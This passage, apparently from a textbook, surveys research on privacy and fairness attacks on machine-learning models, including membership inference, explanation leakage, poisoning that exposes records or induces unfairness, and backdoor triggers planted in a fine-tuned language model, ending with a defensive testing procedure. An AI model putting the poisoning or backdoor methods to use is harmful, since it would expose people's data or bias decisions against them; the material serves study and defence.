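Training a model under a fairness constraint can require its error rates on the training records to be nearly the same for every group. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that this can weaken privacy for the people it is meant to help. If a group is small or hard to learn, the model can meet the constraint by memorising that group's records, which makes it easier to infer whose records were in the training data.

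The table shows results for the people the ordinary model served worst, in artificial data and in law school records. The attack is membership inference, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data and training | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, ordinary | 47.8% | 41.6% | 60.7% |
| Artificial, equal errors | 81.2% | 53.8% | 68.3% |
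| Law school, ordinary | 43.4% | 10.8% | 71.1% |
| Law school, equal errors | 54.3% | 11.8% | 81.8% |

In the law school data, the constraint raised this group's accuracy by 11 points on training records but by only 1 point on new ones. The largest difference in error rates between white and non-white students fell from 23.6 points to 0.2 on training records, but only from 16.5 to 11.2 on new ones. These students therefore lost privacy for almost no gain in accuracy on new records.

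The attacker in this test used the best possible loss threshold for each subgroup, which a real attacker could only estimate. Average accuracy also doesn't show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence. The figures are therefore better evidence that the constraint increased leakage than of how much harm a real attacker could do.

The law school models were decision trees with up to ten levels. When the trees were limited to five levels, the fairness constraint raised the attack's accuracy only from 56% to 58%, because such small trees can't memorise much. A developer can also adjust a trained model's decisions without changing the model. On artificial data, this lowered the attack's accuracy on the worst-served group from 64% to 55%. But it equalised the errors mainly by reducing the model's accuracy for another group, from 85% to 48% on new records.

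*When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2023) partly contradicts these results. In tests with more than 160 models, binary classifiers unexpectedly resisted existing attacks after fairness training. A new attack that compares the biased model's predictions with the fair model's did much better. An operator who replaces a biased model with a fair one could therefore expose information about the training data if outsiders have saved the old model's predictions.

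### Explanations that reveal members

Gradient explanations can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training pushes the scores of training records towards 0 or 1, and the slopes shrink near those values, as in the mail filter example. The explanations for training records therefore tend to contain smaller numbers.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested an attack that uses a model's explanation to infer whether a record was in the training data. The attack calculates the variance of the numbers in the explanation and classifies the record as training data if the variance is low. They ran it 100 times on each of six datasets.

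| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack failed on the two models that were barely overfitted. It also failed on photos, because gradients vary so much between images. An attacker who could calculate the loss learned nothing more from the explanation, so explanations add the most risk when a service publishes them but hides its scores.

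LIME gave the attacker no advantage over guessing, but the researchers tested it only on models trained on 1,000 records, and in that smaller test the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data. LIME may also seem safe because of the same weakness that lets companies hide a biased model from it: it uses unrealistic inputs, which reveal little about how the model treats real records.

Some explanations list the training records that most influenced a decision, which reveals those records directly. Shokri, Strobel and Zick recovered almost the whole training set for some datasets with many features by choosing their queries carefully. Records from minorities were at high risk of being revealed because unusual records tend to have more influence.

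Later work mostly confirms that explanations can leak private information. According to *DeepLeak* (2026), researchers have inferred people's race and gender from explanations and reconstructed a model's private inputs from Shapley values. It also describes differentially private ways to compute explanations. Replacing a black box with a simpler model doesn't necessarily protect privacy. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a study in which membership inference worked better on interpretable decision trees than on black-box models. *SoK* (2026) reports the same for simple models that imitate a black box to explain it.

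### Poison that exposes other people's records

An attacker who can add training data can make it easier to detect whether someone else's record is in the training set. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) did this in *Truth Serum* by adding copies of the record with a wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, so if the correctly labelled original is also in the training set, it becomes an outlier with a large influence on the model. Correctly labelled copies would not work, because they would make the model confident about the record whether or not the original was in the training set.

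An experiment on CIFAR-10 using the likelihood-ratio attack showed that data poisoning can make training-data inference easier. For one photo of a ship, the model's confidence in the correct label was 99.99–100% if it had trained on the photo and 99.98–100% if it hadn't, so the two cases were almost impossible to tell apart. Adding 16 mislabelled copies of the photo to the training data changed the ranges to 0.4–28.5% if the model had also trained on the correctly labelled original and 0–2.4% if it hadn't.

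Across 250 randomly chosen photos, adding eight mislabelled copies of each to the training data raised the share of training-set members found from 7% to 59%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of the candidates were members, about 86% of the flagged photos would be members, compared with 41% without poisoning. Poisoning had the largest effect on the photos that had been hardest to identify. Among the hardest 5%, four copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed, because a single confidence threshold then worked nearly as well as 128 shadow models.

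The attacker has to know the photo, or a similar one, before training and has to get wrong labels past any reviewer. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide the poison, and their attempts to improve the attack by also altering the image failed.

The attack also works on text. Tramèr and colleagues added 64 sentences to a language model's training data, which reduced the median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

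Later attackers moved the poison into pretrained models that others download and fine-tune. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that first makes a language model memorise the target text. If the victim's fine-tuning data don't contain that text, the model partly forgets it and its loss on the text rises, which reveals that the text was absent. The survey notes that the experiments used smaller models. *Forget to Flourish* (2024) tampered with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for a similar purpose. The model's perplexity on validation text hardly changed, so a victim who checks only how well the model predicts text would miss the tampering.

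### Poison that makes a model unfair

An attacker can make a classifier unfair without lowering its accuracy. Suppose a bank's classifier decides on loans for 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group deserve one. At first, it wrongly refuses 10 people and wrongly approves 10 in each group. After the attacker poisons the training data, the classifier wrongly refuses 18 and wrongly approves 2 in group A, and does the reverse in group B. Accuracy is still 80% in both groups, but the classifier now approves 34 people in A and 66 in B.

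The ratio of these approval rates is 0.52. A US guideline for employment decisions, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, used the two-level optimisation that describes poisoning in general, but with an objective that rewards unfairness:

A = Σ loss(disadvantaged, labelled "approve") + λ × Σ loss(advantaged, labelled "refuse")

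Here λ balances the sizes of the two groups. The attacker looks for training records that maximize A, which pushes the model to refuse the first group and approve the second.

In a test on the records of 6,167 defendants from the COMPAS dispute, the attack made the classifier more unfair and had a smaller effect on accuracy. A standard attack on accuracy did much less harm to fairness. An attacker who knew only similar data could also succeed, but once poison exceeded about 20% of the records, the results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Poison designed for a logistic regression also worked well on support vector machines, but less well on decision trees.

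Few outsiders could supply a fifth of a company's training data, but a dishonest developer could, and careless labelling might have a similar effect without any attacker. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) confirmed the risk with two other kinds of attack, one of them more subtle, but did not determine whether defences against ordinary poisoning would stop them. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents a method for attacking accuracy and fairness together.

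### One remedy for two risks

Limiting each record's influence protects against leakage and also helps against small amounts of poison. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether sentences are positive or negative. They planted a backdoor trigger in some of the 67,349 training records. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

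| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | nearly 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training lowered accuracy by up to 2 points at ε = 8 and up to 8 points at ε = 1.

The protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows because private training limits each record's influence separately. The gradients of poisoned records point in much the same direction, so their sum grows with each added record while the noise stays the same. The formal guarantee stops being meaningful at an even smaller number of records, as it does for a phone number that appears in several training sequences. The protection against 67 poisoned records is therefore an experimental result that the proof does not cover.

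It also has the same cause as the damage to the digit 8. Private training cannot distinguish a few dozen poisoned records from a few dozen honest records of an unusual group, so it suppresses what the model learns from both.

Other studies disagree about the benefit. Waheed and colleagues cite one in which private models were sometimes easier to poison than ordinary ones, and another that attributes the benefit to clipping alone and finds clipping useful only when ε is too large to guarantee much. Both studies used simpler or smaller models. A filter that deletes out-of-place words needs fewer resources than private training and worked better against large amounts of poison for this backdoor. It cut the trigger's success to about 8% or less at every level of poisoning, but it would miss a trigger made of ordinary language.

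### Testing several risks on one model

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, measured side effects in 32 language models modified to reduce harmful output, bias or privacy leaks. They had modified 18 of the models themselves, and the researchers who developed the methods had released the other 14. In 128 of 166 tests (77%), the modification significantly changed a risk it was not meant to affect, usually for the worse. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results at the usual 5% level. A statistically significant change can still be small, though, and a 100% increase means little if the original risk was tiny.

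A data-extraction attack sometimes revealed a side effect that direct questions did not. In four cases, the researchers also gave the original model the same amount of harmless fine-tuning. This did not increase the other risk, so the remedy itself probably caused the increase. In five cases, they prevented training from changing the neurons that seemed to link the two risks. This offset at least 35% of the unwanted increase, and the remedy still met its original goal.

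A deployer can apply the same before-and-after approach to one classifier. The Amulet software includes attacks and measurements for most of these tests, but it can't yet combine two defences that both act during training. A sensible order would be:

1. Check the training data for poison first, because poison can distort both the leakage tests and the group error rates.
2. Train the model several times without any remedy. Record its accuracy, each group's error rates, and the share of each group's members that a strong attack finds at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The variation between runs shows which later differences could be chance.
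3. Add private training, choose its settings afresh, and repeat every measurement. Include the search for settings in the privacy budget, because it can leak information too.
4. Add the fairness correction and repeat the measurements. Judge fairness on new records, and check that the correction hasn't broken the privacy guarantee.
5. Plant known poison in copies of the training data and retrain. Use several amounts, because a test with only 67 records would have made private training look like a complete defence, and one with only 3,367 would have made it look useless. Include mislabelled copies of a few real records to see whether they become easier to detect.
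6. Repeat the membership attack with the explanations that users will receive. This comes last because the explanations depend on the finished model, and the deployer can still change their format without retraining.
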